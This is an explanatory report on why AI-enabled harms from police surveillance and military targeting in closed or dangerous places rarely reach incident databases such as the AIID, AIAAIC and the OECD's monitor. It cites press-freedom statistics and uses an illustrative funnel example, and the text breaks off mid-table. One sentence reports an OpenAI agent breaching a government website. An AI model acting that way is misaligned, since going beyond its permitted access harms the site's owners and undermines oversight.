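# Documenting AI-Enabled Harms Where Local Investigation Is Dangerous

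## What is being documented, and why is it dangerous to investigate on the spot?

AI-enabled harm is injury, death, detention or another rights violation in which someone used an AI system or is credibly alleged to have used one. Police use these systems to recognise faces and pick out suspects, and armies use them to sort intelligence and propose targets. Some of the harm happens where independent reporters cannot work because the authorities bar, jail or, in some wars, kill them. The journalists, human rights researchers and lawyers who try to document these cases therefore do much of their work from other countries.

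Suppose face recognition software compares a still from a shop camera with a police photo archive and returns the wrong man, and officers arrest him. In a country with working courts and a free press, his lawyer can demand to know how the police identified him, a judge can order them to hand over the match, and a newspaper can print his story. The police department will probably at least admit that it owns the software. In a country where the police deny having such a system, he may never learn why he was arrested. His lawyer, if he has one, has no document to ask for, and a reporter who asks about the cameras may be jailed too. People outside the country hear only his family's account of the detention, which doesn't mention the software.

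Documenting that arrest requires showing that the police detained the man, that they were using a face recognition system, and that a match from it led them to him. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. A purchase contract can prove that the police own the software without linking it to any arrest. A released prisoner who can describe his months in a cell may have no idea how the police identified him.

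### Incidents, hazards and harms

Much of the vocabulary comes from two public collections. Editors build the AI Incident Database (AIID) from reports that people submit, while the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers news automatically.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, whether the harm is to people, property or the environment. A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if other causes mattered more. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The harm is "alleged" because the database records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on whether each is true.

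The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including violations of human rights. It defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The same event can therefore be classified differently in the two collections. If a robot moves violently until a worker cuts its power, and nobody is hurt, the event is a near harm and therefore an incident in the AIID, but it looks like a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

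Both definitions cover harm from technology that works as its owners intended, such as when software correctly identifies a protester and the police then beat her for protesting. Atherton and McGregor explicitly include malicious and institutionally produced harm, and they give surveillance as one example of misuse.

Both definitions require a causal link, though, and that link is often the hardest thing to prove from abroad. "AI-enabled harm" is a looser term that covers cases where good evidence shows an army used a targeting system during a campaign, but the system's role in a particular strike is uncertain. The AIID also has a category called an AI issue, for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". This category is awkward for closed countries because it groups harms that haven't occurred with harms that haven't been detected, and an undetected harm may already have put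 someone in prison.

### Who uses AI in these ways

These cases repeatedly involve states using AI for surveillance, repression or military operations. In surveillance, police might use cameras with face recognition to log everyone who joins a march. Repression means acting against critics or a distrusted minority, as when police software flags residents as suspicious and officers detain them. Military uses include targeting support systems, which sort intelligence data and suggest or rank targets for people to approve. For example, an analyst might approve a house the software suggested, and an aircraft then bombs it.

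None of this is limited to dictatorships. Surveillance technologies erode rights in both democratic and authoritarian settings, according to the *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026), a survey by the London-based campaign group Privacy International. A free press also protects people mainly where its reporters can go, and a democracy may cause harm in places they cannot reach.

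Gaza is the plainest case. Israel has courts and a critical domestic press, but it bans independent foreign journalists from entering. A more recent case involves the United States. Alex Pasternack's *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, May 2026) describes how several news outlets showed that a strike on an elementary school in Iran, which killed 175 people, was probably American. The Pentagon at first disputed this. Reporters could not visit the site and relied on commercial satellite images, many of them from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company. On March 6, within a week of the start of the war, Planet began to delay the release of its images of the region. By April 4, the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold such images indefinitely.

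Planet's stated reason was that adversaries might use fresh images to target allied troops and civilians. That concern is real, but it justifies a short delay better than an open-ended one. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks would have solved the targeting problem. CJR does not claim that AI played a part in the school strike, but the case is relevant because a government with a free press at home limited what that press could see of a war abroad without censoring any newspapers.

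### What can happen to an investigator

The gravest danger is death. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation in New York, counted 129 journalists and media workers killed in 2025, the most since its records began in 1992 (*Record 129 press members killed in 2025*, 2026). At least 104 of them died amid armed conflict. CPJ classifies 47 of the deaths as deliberate killings over the victims' work and holds Israel responsible for 81 percent of those. The Israeli military says it never deliberately targets journalists (CP24, *Israel committed two thirds of record press killings in 2025*, 2026).

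*Six in seven journalist murders go unpunished, UNESCO reports* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the latest figures from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. UNESCO counted 189 journalists killed in 2024 and 2025, a fifth more than in the previous two years, and 127 of them died in conflict zones. Nobody has been punished in 86 percent of killings. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that at least 34 more had been killed over the past year and that impunity in conflict settings was close to 100 percent.

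These totals differ widely. For 2025, UNESCO lists 32 killings in Palestine. CPJ attributes 86 deaths that year to Israeli fire and says that more than 60 percent of the victims were Palestinians reporting from Gaza, which makes at least 52. The rules for inclusion probably explain much of the difference. CPJ counts any death that it has reasonable grounds to think may be connected with the person's work, including accidental deaths in a war zone. Reporters Without Borders (RSF 2026) says that the Israeli army has killed more than 220 journalists in Gaza since October 2023, at least 70 of them while they were working. Journalists have employers, bylines and colleagues who report their deaths. If inclusion rules can change even these totals so much, counts of anonymous detainees deserve more caution.

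Visiting the site of an attack is itself dangerous. On August 25, 2025, Israel struck Nasser Hospital in Gaza in what CPJ calls a "double-tap" attack, meaning repeated strikes on the same place, and killed at least 20 people, including five journalists. Israel said it was aiming at a Hamas camera, but a Reuters investigation found that the camera belonged to Reuters and had been there for months with the military's knowledge. Small drones have widened the area in which visitors risk being attacked. CPJ linked two press deaths to drones in 2023 and 39 in 2025, including that of the French photojournalist Antoni Lallican, whom a Russian drone killed in Ukraine's Donetsk region. A drone strike alone is not evidence of AI, however, because a pilot watching a video feed may have chosen the target.

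Prison is the more common fate outside war zones. CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* counts 330 journalists in government custody on December 1, 2025, down from a record 384 a year earlier. China held 50, Myanmar 30, Israel 29 and Russia 27. Nearly half of the 330 had not been sentenced. Almost a third of the case files contained reports of mistreatment, and a fifth contained claims of torture or beatings. Because the census covers a single day, it leaves out anyone arrested and released between two Decembers, even though a few weeks in a cell may be enough to stop a story.

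The charges against these prisoners could also be used against anyone who helps an investigator based abroad. About 61 percent of the prisoners face "anti-state" charges, which include terrorism and taking money from a foreign government. Police in Beijing arrested Dong Yuyu, an editor and columnist, while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat, and a court sentenced him to seven years for espionage. Israeli police accused Farah Abu Ayash, a Palestinian reporter, of "contact with a foreign agent" and, according to her lawyer, did not elaborate. Elsewhere, prosecutors have treated cooperation with exiled media as a crime.

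"Foreign agent" laws restrict or punish people who take money or direction from abroad. Russia has long fined and jailed independent journalists who accept foreign funds, and CPJ has found the tactic spreading to Azerbaijan, Hungary, El Salvador and Nicaragua. If a human rights group in London or New York pays a local researcher to photograph cameras or interview former detainees, the payment itself may give prosecutors grounds for a case. Secrecy laws also restrict what official sources can reveal. A state can declare the make of a police database or the way its army picks targets a defence secret, and an engineer can then go to prison for describing it accurately to a reporter.

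RSF, which scores 180 countries and territories each year, found that legal conditions for journalism worsened in 110 of them between 2025 and 2026, more than any other part of its index, and it blames national security laws in particular. It now rates 52.2 percent of countries as "difficult" or "very serious", up from 13.7 percent in 2002. China ranks 178th, Iran 177th, Russia 172nd, Iraq 162nd, Palestine 156th, Ethiopia 148th, Israel 116th and the United States 64th. UNESCO's *World Trends in Freedom of Expression and Media Development* (2025) reports that a global index of freedom of expression has fallen by 10 percent since 2012.

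The ban on foreign reporters entering Gaza keeps them safe but leaves local journalists to do the reporting alone. Communications there are also wrecked, and many people have been displaced. Even CPJ, which documents killings of journalists worldwide, says it is "difficult to investigate the circumstances of each death" there. Much of the evidence from the time no longer exists, and CPJ expects that the number of journalists Israel deliberately killed may never be known.

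A communications blackout goes further, because it also cuts off the residents who might have sent out what they saw. Iran is the extreme example. An uprising began there in December 2025, and early in 2026 the authorities blocked most Western media and shut down nearly all communications. CJR reported that by May 2026 the blackout was the longest in history. It was still in force when the American and Israeli air campaign began, so for part of the spring investigators had neither a normal flow of messages from the ground nor new images from the main satellite supplier. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator who works with material anyone can obtain, such as videos and satellite images, told CJR that independent checks matter most in "the first twenty-four to seventy-two hours after a strike", while the competing accounts are still unsettled. A witness who gets back online months later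 can still help, but by then the rubble may have been cleared and people may already be familiar with the official account.

Governments can also suppress evidence without cutting the network, by frightening the people who use it. When Iranian drones hit targets across the Gulf during the same war, authoritarian governments there detained dozens of locals and foreigners as they tried to keep pictures of the attacks from circulating. Remote investigators depend heavily on this kind of material, such as a clip filmed from a balcony and posted within the hour. The people who film it usually have no editor, lawyer or training in how to hide.

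The system under investigation may also expose the people who talk about it, a danger that sets this subject apart from most investigative reporting. If a reporter meets a technician who maintains a city's face recognition network, cameras on the way to the café can record both of them. Phone interception can show that their phones were in the same place for an hour, and if the police seize either phone, extraction software can copy its contacts and messages. Privacy International covers each of these tools, along with spyware and social media monitoring, and finds that states are expanding them to control particular groups, including journalists and human rights defenders. An investigator may therefore have to assume that the better the system works, the more dangerous it is to ask anyone about it in person, and protecting sources becomes a separate problem.

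Leaving the country reduces these risks but does not end them. Many who leave face transnational repression, in which a government threatens, surveils or attacks critics who live abroad. Russia pursues exiled journalists through its courts, according to RSF, and CPJ has documented Iran threatening violence against independent journalists' families.

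## How does an event get into an AI incident database?

An incident database can hold only what somebody has already reported. The AIID's editors and the software behind the OECD's monitor work from news articles, court filings and similar documents rather than investigating events on site. Anything that stops reporters from covering a case can therefore also keep it out of the databases.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel with six filters, and an event that fails any one of them never appears. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who will report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions. The paper covers AI harms in general,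 with worked cases that include chatbots and self-driving cars, but the funnel is just as useful for thinking about repression.

### What repression does at each filter

Detection is the easy part in the case of the man whom police arrested after a false face recognition match, because his family knows that he is gone. Even a very closed state struggles to hide deaths and detentions from relatives and neighbours. Surveillance on its own is much easier to hide. If cameras log a woman's face at a march and an official later refuses her a passport, she may never learn that the two are connected. Detection therefore probably depends more on the kind of harm than on the kind of government.

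Attribution, which Mengesha and colleagues define as recognising the harm as an AI failure, is harder. That definition fits a crashed robotaxi better than a police system that worked as the police intended. For repression, it matters more whether anyone outside the police learns that AI was involved. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), point out that people may never be able to determine whether a harm would have happened without the system. They are describing AI incidents in general, including those in countries with courts and regulators, and outsiders have even less evidence when the police deny having the system.

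Recording suffers less than one might expect because police states keep files, but the only record linking the match to the arrest may be on a police server. Paeth and colleagues note that system logs can leave out what an investigator needs and can be destroyed or corrupted. Families and bystanders could make an independent record, such as a video, but they have good reason to delete it before the next checkpoint.

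More incidents are probably lost at disclosure than at any other stage, because a record has to reach someone who will publish it, and the person who passes it on may go to prison. Mengesha and colleagues give a moderate chance of inclusion to terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security. That seems too high for countries where prosecutors treat ordinary journalism as a crime against the state.

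Governments rarely volunteer information about the harm their AI systems cause, even in open countries. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and looked for public acknowledgements from whoever built or used the system. They found only one among the recurring cases in which governments had harmed members of the public, including through wrongful arrests.

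A witness could in principle report directly to a database. The AIID accepts anonymous submissions, which made up 934 of the 5,866 it had received when Mengesha and colleagues were writing. But most submissions are published news articles, so the typical anonymous contributor is passing on a story rather than giving testimony. A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has a form called *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. The form requires an email address and the sender's real name, and AIAAIC promises strict confidence, which doesn't help someone whose phone the police have seized.

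Publication doesn't guarantee that an event enters a database either. If an exile website reports the man's arrest in a language few outsiders read, a contributor who can read it or software that can process it still has to find the story.

Finally, the event must be in scope. Atherton and McGregor require harm or near harm, a causal role for AI, a specific event, an identifiable AI system and adequate evidence. The exact model can remain unknown, but at least one source must establish that AI was involved. The guide ranks sources for starting a new entry, with public documents such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures first, independent reporting second and witnesses' social media posts last. Closed countries produce few of these public documents, so their cases tend to begin with weaker sources.

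Under the guide, editors should also generally leave out aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events. This rule makes sense for a collection used to count and compare events, but evidence of repression often takes this form, such as a leaked tally of how many people the software flagged, without their names. Editors can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if the source describes a bounded operation, but it then counts as a single entry regardless of how many people the police detained.

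### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI-enabled policing harms 100 people in an open country and 100 in a closed one. Each probability below is the chance that a case passes a filter, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Filter | Open country: chance of passing | Cases left of 100 | Closed country: chance of passing | Cases left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
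| Detection | 0.9 | 90 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Attribution to AI | 0.7 | 63 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 57 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 45 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 23 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.16 |

For the open country, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 is about 0.20, so the database records about 20 of the 100 harms. For the closed country, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 is about 0.0016, or roughly 0.2 recorded harms per 100. A harm in the open country is about 126 times as likely to enter the database.

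No single filter comes close to explaining that gap. The largest difference is at disclosure, where a case in the open country is eight times as likely to get through as one in the closed country. The ratio is 3.5 at attribution, 2.5 at capture and 1.8 at recording. Because the effects of moderate obstacles multiply, a government can keep nearly every case out without making any one step impossible. The open country also loses four-fifths of its cases, even without censorship.

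More work by a database's editors would add few cases from the closed country. If they captured every published report, the country's total would rise from 0.16 to 0.81 cases per 100. If disclosure instead became as easy as in the open country and nothing else changed, the total would be about 1.3.

It also shows that comparing raw counts can mislead badly. If ten times as many people were harmed in the closed country as in the open one, the database would still hold only one or two cases from the closed country against 20 from the open one, and a careless reader would conclude that the open country was much worse. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a lack of records does not mean a country has had no incidents. Mengesha and colleagues add that even honest counts mix how readily people report harm, how widely the systems are used, and how often each use causes harm. Estimating the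 true total from such a distorted record is a separate statistical problem.

The example oversimplifies by treating each harm as if it went through the funnel alone. In practice, one leaked police file can carry thousands of cases past attribution, recording and disclosure at once. A closed country is therefore likely to yield no cases for years and then a great many in a single week. The invented detection figure of 0.9 is also surely too high for surveillance that never leads to an arrest, and the rule on aggregate claims could push the figure for scope well below 0.9.

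### How three databases collect their entries

The AIID relies on people to submit reports through a public web form. Anyone can do so, and an editor reviews each report before it enters the collection, but few people submit regularly. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each while most had submitted one, and that the most prolific were current or former AIID editors.

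Most contributors submit articles they happen to have read. Some set up keyword alerts or run searches, and some use Google Translate and language models to cover sources in other languages. The collection therefore partly reflects what a small group of people reads. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language reporting and wealthy countries to be overrepresented, and they list press freedom among the factors that affect coverage.

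One editor's curiosity can greatly increase the number of incidents a database records for a country. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incident numbers that the AIID added from May to July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there, looked more closely at the local coverage, and then worked backward to find earlier incidents that the foreign press had missed. Atherton warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often such harms happen in Kosovo.

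The search shows that databases can quickly record more incidents with little effort. But it succeeded because Kosovo's own media had already published the stories. In a country where no local outlet could print them, the same search would have found little or nothing.

AIM replaces the contributors with software. According to the OECD's description of its method, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. AIM retrieves the events with tags such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition". A small language model discards those that appear irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way. If the articles' classifications differ from the event's, AIM uses the most common classification among the articles, and if no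 article describes an incident or a hazard, it removes the event. Finally, a model compares the new event with the most similar existing entries to determine whether to merge them.

The method gives the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) a much wider reach than 123 people could manage. Entries dated November 10, 2026 include events in Serbia, Türkiye, South Korea and Bulgaria. By then AIM held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,712 when its newest entries were dated October 31, an increase of roughly 22 a day.

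That total is more than eleven times the AIID's highest incident number, but the two are not comparable. AIM counts hazards as well as incidents, and hazards made up 5,312 of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in 2026. AIM also contains many more duplicates and general trend stories. When they searched it for cases from 2025 in which American chatbot users harmed themselves, they got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and trend stories.

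AIM's reach doesn't help much with repression, because the attribution problem returns at the start of the process. If a newspaper reports a detention without mentioning AI, the event will probably not carry an AI tag, so it will never reach the language models. AIM also adds articles to an event for only up to four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. If the first reports of an air strike don't mention a targeting system and an investigation reveals one eight months later, AIM can still record the investigation, but as a new event detached from the original coverage. The same rule can produce several entries for one harm when a famous case draws repeated coverage.

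Official announcements, by contrast, get into the databases easily. At the end of October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* logged as hazards both Poland's purchase of American military drones and Kim Jong-un's announcement that North Korea would put AI into its own military drones. A closed state can therefore appear in the data mainly through what its leaders choose to announce.

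AIAAIC works more like the AIID. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an open public resource independent of government and industry. People submit cases through an English-language form, and reviewers check them against a user guide. AIAAIC reported having more than 1,000 entries in an undated description that beSpacific reposted as *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*.

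AIAAIC differs from the other two mainly in that it accepts controversies as well as incidents. It is particularly interested in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash. This may suit secret police software better than the AIID's requirement of a specific event, since a dispute over a hidden system might qualify without an identified victim. But there still has to be a public dispute, and police states tend to prevent those.

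Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably draw on largely the same sources, and AIAAIC also relies on public reports. If no newspaper has covered an arrest, all three databases are therefore likely to miss it.

### Why legal reporting duties do not fill the gap

A law that made operators report harm could in principle bypass several filters. The operator knows which system it used and holds the logs, and the law would require it to disclose them. Aviation works somewhat like this, with specialist teams that investigate accidents and publish what they find, but existing AI laws do much less.

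The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest reporting duty. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues find that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. A provider or deployer could therefore comply with the law without the incident ever reaching a database.

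The duty mostly doesn't apply to military cases. Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, a private contractor or anyone else. The exclusion covers targeting support systems but not face recognition systems that police use for ordinary law enforcement inside the EU. However, a police force in Iran or China that uses such a system at home has no duty to tell a European regulator about it.

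The American laws are narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The wrongful arrest of one man fits none of these categories, and the company that sold the police their cameras is unlikely to be a developer the laws cover. The laws also don't require public disclosure.

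As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. Australia may come to require them too. In November 2026 its prime minister announced a regulator that would make rapid reporting compulsory, according to an AI-written summary on the OECD's monitor. The announcement followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website.

Wider mandatory reporting laws would probably help with accidents and careless companies. They are poorly suited to deliberate repression, because a reporting duty works only if the operator fears the regulator more than it fears disclosure. When the operator is the interior ministry, the regulator belongs to the same government, which may regard the arrest as a success. Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even under mandatory reporting, since operators don't always know enough about their own systems and some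 will have lost or destroyed the logs. Their prediction concerns operators who are legally required to answer, a requirement most of the states in question have not placed on themselves.

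## What do the databases miss, and what do they record badly?

No law obliges police or armies to report most of these harms, so the databases depend on the press, and their coverage is very uneven. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3 percent of the incidents in AIM and about 4.2 percent of those in the AIID. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. If recorded incidents were proportional to population, Africa's share would be about four times as large in the AIID and about fourteen times as large in AIM.

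Exposure, meaning how many people or decisions an AI system could have harmed, would be a better denominator than population. But Mengesha and colleagues find that for most kinds of AI harm, the necessary data on use either does not exist or is not public. Suppose, for illustration, that Africa had 5 percent of the world's exposure. The AIID's 4.2 percent would then be almost proportionate, while AIM's share would be only about a quarter of what it should be. We therefore can't tell from the percentages how much is missing. However, the two databases' shares differ by a factor of three for the same continent and period, and exposure can't explain that difference.

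One likely reason for the difference is that the AIID's editors deliberately scan African news sources and fact-checking services, as Iradukunda notes. Such searches can noticeably change the African share because the collection is small. If 4.2 percent of its roughly 1,600 incidents are African, that is about 68 entries, and another 15 would raise the share to about 5.1 percent.

Most of the African cases are deepfakes, scams and fraud. Fact-checkers can find deepfakes online because a deepfake has to circulate to be effective, whereas a police watchlist may work best if nobody outside the police knows about it. Iradukunda thinks harms in less visible institutions are probably underreported. The AIID's recent additions fit that explanation. Judging by the titles Atherton lists, six of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 concern events in Africa, and none of the six involves police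 or soldiers. The closest is Incident 1606, in which face verification failures reportedly disrupted access to social grants in South Africa.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted 905 entries in AIAAIC on May 5, 2024. The United States accounted for 46.9 percent of them, the United Kingdom for 6.5 percent, China for 5.9 percent and India for 2.3 percent. An entry filed under China may concern either a company's chatbot or a police camera, so China's third place doesn't show that AIAAIC covers Chinese repression well.

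The AIID had no country field when Agarwal and Nene examined it, but its sources and subjects also leaned toward English-language media and American companies. The Guardian supplied the most reports, 143, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. The seven most frequent deployers, meaning whoever put the system to use, were six American companies and "unknown". Tesla had the most incidents, 39, and no government was among the seven.

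Combining the databases does not remove their bias toward English-language sources. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws 1,331 incidents involving children from AIM, AIAAIC and the AIID, and warns that under-reported regions are probably underrepresented because all three rely mainly on such sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI developers and users. In the study of children, every case came through a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, and none included the child's own account. A prisoner in a closed country also depends on a third party to report the harm, and that person may not be allowed to visit.

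### Does press freedom explain the gaps?

Limited press freedom probably explains some of the gaps, but no published study appears to have tested whether countries with less press freedom have fewer AI incidents on record. The closest study, *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), covers ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. It compares whether the AIID held any incident for a country in a given year with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how far a government has moved its services online.

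A rise of 0.1 in a country's online services score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a drop of about 10 percentage points in its chance of having any recorded incident. The evidence is thin because that estimate passes only the loose 10 percent test of statistical significance, and a second model that passes the usual 5 percent test rests on 48 observations from six countries. Among countries with at least one recorded incident, the score did not predict the number of incidents per person.

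Niu suspects that digital bureaucracies deal with failures before the public hears of them, but accepts that the data can't rule out the simpler explanation that these governments fail less. The study has no measure of press freedom, and because all ten countries are democracies, it offers little evidence about China or Iran. Even in a democracy, a clean record may mean only that failures went unreported, and that is much more likely where reporters go to prison.

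A more direct test is possible in principle. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* (2025) includes press-freedom scores among the factors that might affect coverage of disasters and terrorist attacks. It includes scores for both the country where the event happened and the outlet's country, so foreign coverage of a country with little press freedom can be separated from coverage by that country's own media.

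Someone could apply the same design to AI incidents, but the results would be harder to interpret. Seismometers register an earthquake whether or not reporters can reach the area, so a researcher can check the news against an independent list of earthquakes. Nobody has an independent list of arrests that followed a face recognition match in Iran, so a researcher running the regression could not tell whether few reports meant few harms or harms that went unreported.

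### What counts as one incident

Even if the press reported every harm, the totals would depend on how editors divide events into entries. In the AI Incident Database, one entry, *Incident 249*, covers the Chinese government's surveillance of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims throughout Xinjiang, in north-west China, from October 2016 onward. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group based in New York, wrote both of the reports attached to the entry and puts the population affected at 13 million.

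Robotaxis, by contrast, usually get an entry for each mishap. Atherton's list of the batch from May to July 2026 includes 11 such entries. One car reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger got out. Another reportedly caught fire in San Francisco after driving over a firework. A decade of surveillance in Xinjiang has only one entry, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much harm was done.

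The number of reports in an entry is also a poor measure of scale. Richards and colleagues spoke to a prolific submitter who stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. Submitters attached two reports to Incident 249, but many more may have been available.

Editors have good reasons for using a single entry. Paeth and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. Editors can treat the affair as one event or give each family its own entry, and neither choice is clearly right. Mass surveillance looks much more like the benefits scandal than like a car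 crash, which has a time, a place and a vehicle. Dividing Incident 249 by victim would require names and dates that are mostly in police files.

Counting entries can give a very different total from counting cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries described two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least five thousandfold. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from three entries that described whole groups of users. Of the other nine entries, six were individual cases and three were safety tests.

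As a partial remedy, the AIID lets editors add "variants" to an existing entry. A variant is an incident with the same causes, harms and AI system as the one already recorded. Unlike an ordinary incident, it doesn't need to have been published elsewhere first, so editors could in principle add a former detainee's account to Incident 249 even if no newspaper had printed it. In July 2026 that entry had no variants.

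AIM's count of incidents follows news coverage. OECD's *AI-Powered Surveillance in Xinjiang Enables Human Rights Abuses* arose from coverage of the American chips inside the surveillance systems, while OECD's *China's AI Surveillance of Uyghurs Raises Human Rights Concerns* concerns cameras in cities such as Shanghai and Chengdu. The German outlet Table.Media had found public tenders for software to identify Uyghurs, and AIM's second entry consists of four articles from June 16, 2024 that relayed the finding. Two entries are reasonable because they cover different places. But the project in the second had reportedly been running for six years when a reporter found the tenders and AIM logged it.

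### Three months of new entries

The AIID's 148 additions from May to July 2026 give a fair idea of what reaches the database when its editors are busy and well informed. Judging by their titles, one concerns the American strike on a primary school in Iran, in which AI allegedly helped choose the target. Four more concern media about the same war, such as a manipulated satellite image supposedly showing a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Three concern police in the United States. Two of these are about wrongful arrests after face recognition searches, in Maryland and Florida, and the third is about sheriff's deputies in Georgia misusing number-plate data.

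Eight entries, roughly 5 percent of the batch, are about war or police power, compared with 27 that Atherton groups under scams and impersonation. None of the eight concerns an authoritarian government watching, detaining or attacking people under its own rule.

The batch does include an entry from Xinjiang, about a humanoid robot, probably a Unitree G1, that reportedly kicked a boy at a public demonstration. Two other entries describe a robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou and an AI-generated image that reportedly won a photography prize in Hohhot, also in China, before the organisers revoked it. All three are legitimate entries. The robot incident was also hard to hide because it happened in front of a crowd, and the authorities have much less reason to punish someone for reporting it than for describing a police database.

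The previous batch was similar. The AIID added 109 entries from February to April 2026, and Atherton places seven of them under policing, civil liberties and other public-sector failures. All five that Atherton describes come from the United States or England. In one, West Midlands Police reportedly relied on false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot when deciding whether to ban a football club's travelling fans. In another, a Tennessee woman reportedly spent months in jail because of a face recognition error. These governments are probably overrepresented because lawyers and reporters can expose them.

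Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people, accounts for 15 entries, a tenth of the later batch and more than twice as many as the whole of Africa. Atherton's search of the local press produced an apparent surge. Six of the 15 events happened between August and December 2025, and the other nine between April 30 and May 30, 2026, shortly before a snap election. A chart by date of entry would show all 15 in one quarter. A chart by date of event would be better, but it would still mix any real increase before the election with the effect of Atherton's closer attention.

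Atherton's earlier searches of Balkan media had the same effect. In early 2026 they led to new entries for fake videos of Croatian public figures, including one from 2023 that used the footballer Luka Modrić and three from 2024. Anyone who assumed that the entry numbers followed the order of events would date the Croatian wave more than a year too late.

### One strike, several records

AIM can also make one event look like several. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a single entry, *Incident 1492*, for the school strike itself, which took place in the town of Minab on February 28, 2026. The entry's title contains both "purportedly" and "reportedly". According to its description, American forces may have mistaken the school for a military site because of outdated data. It also says that the campaign used the Maven Smart System, a targeting support system from the American company Palantir,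 which reportedly included Anthropic's Claude model. It does not say that Maven selected the school. One of the two attached reports is a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", so readers see at once that AI's role is disputed.

The same page also has machine-assigned labels, which are much less reliable. They give the main cause of the risk as "AI", the intent as "unintentional", and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness. A researcher who downloads the data and filters it by these labels will find the destruction of the school recorded as an AI malfunction. The main-cause field is close to useless for war and repression. Incident 249 also lists "AI" as the main cause, even though the entry names the Chinese government as the alleged developer and deployer and the labels mark the harm as intentional.

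The OECD's AIM has at least four entries that link AI to the school strike: *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* and *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*. Language models wrote their text and chose their labels.

| AIM entry | AI's role in the strike | Deaths | Label |
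|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Targeting Error* | "caused a fatal targeting error" | 165–180 | Hazard |
| *Project Maven* | "contributed to a mistaken attack" | Over 175 | Incident |
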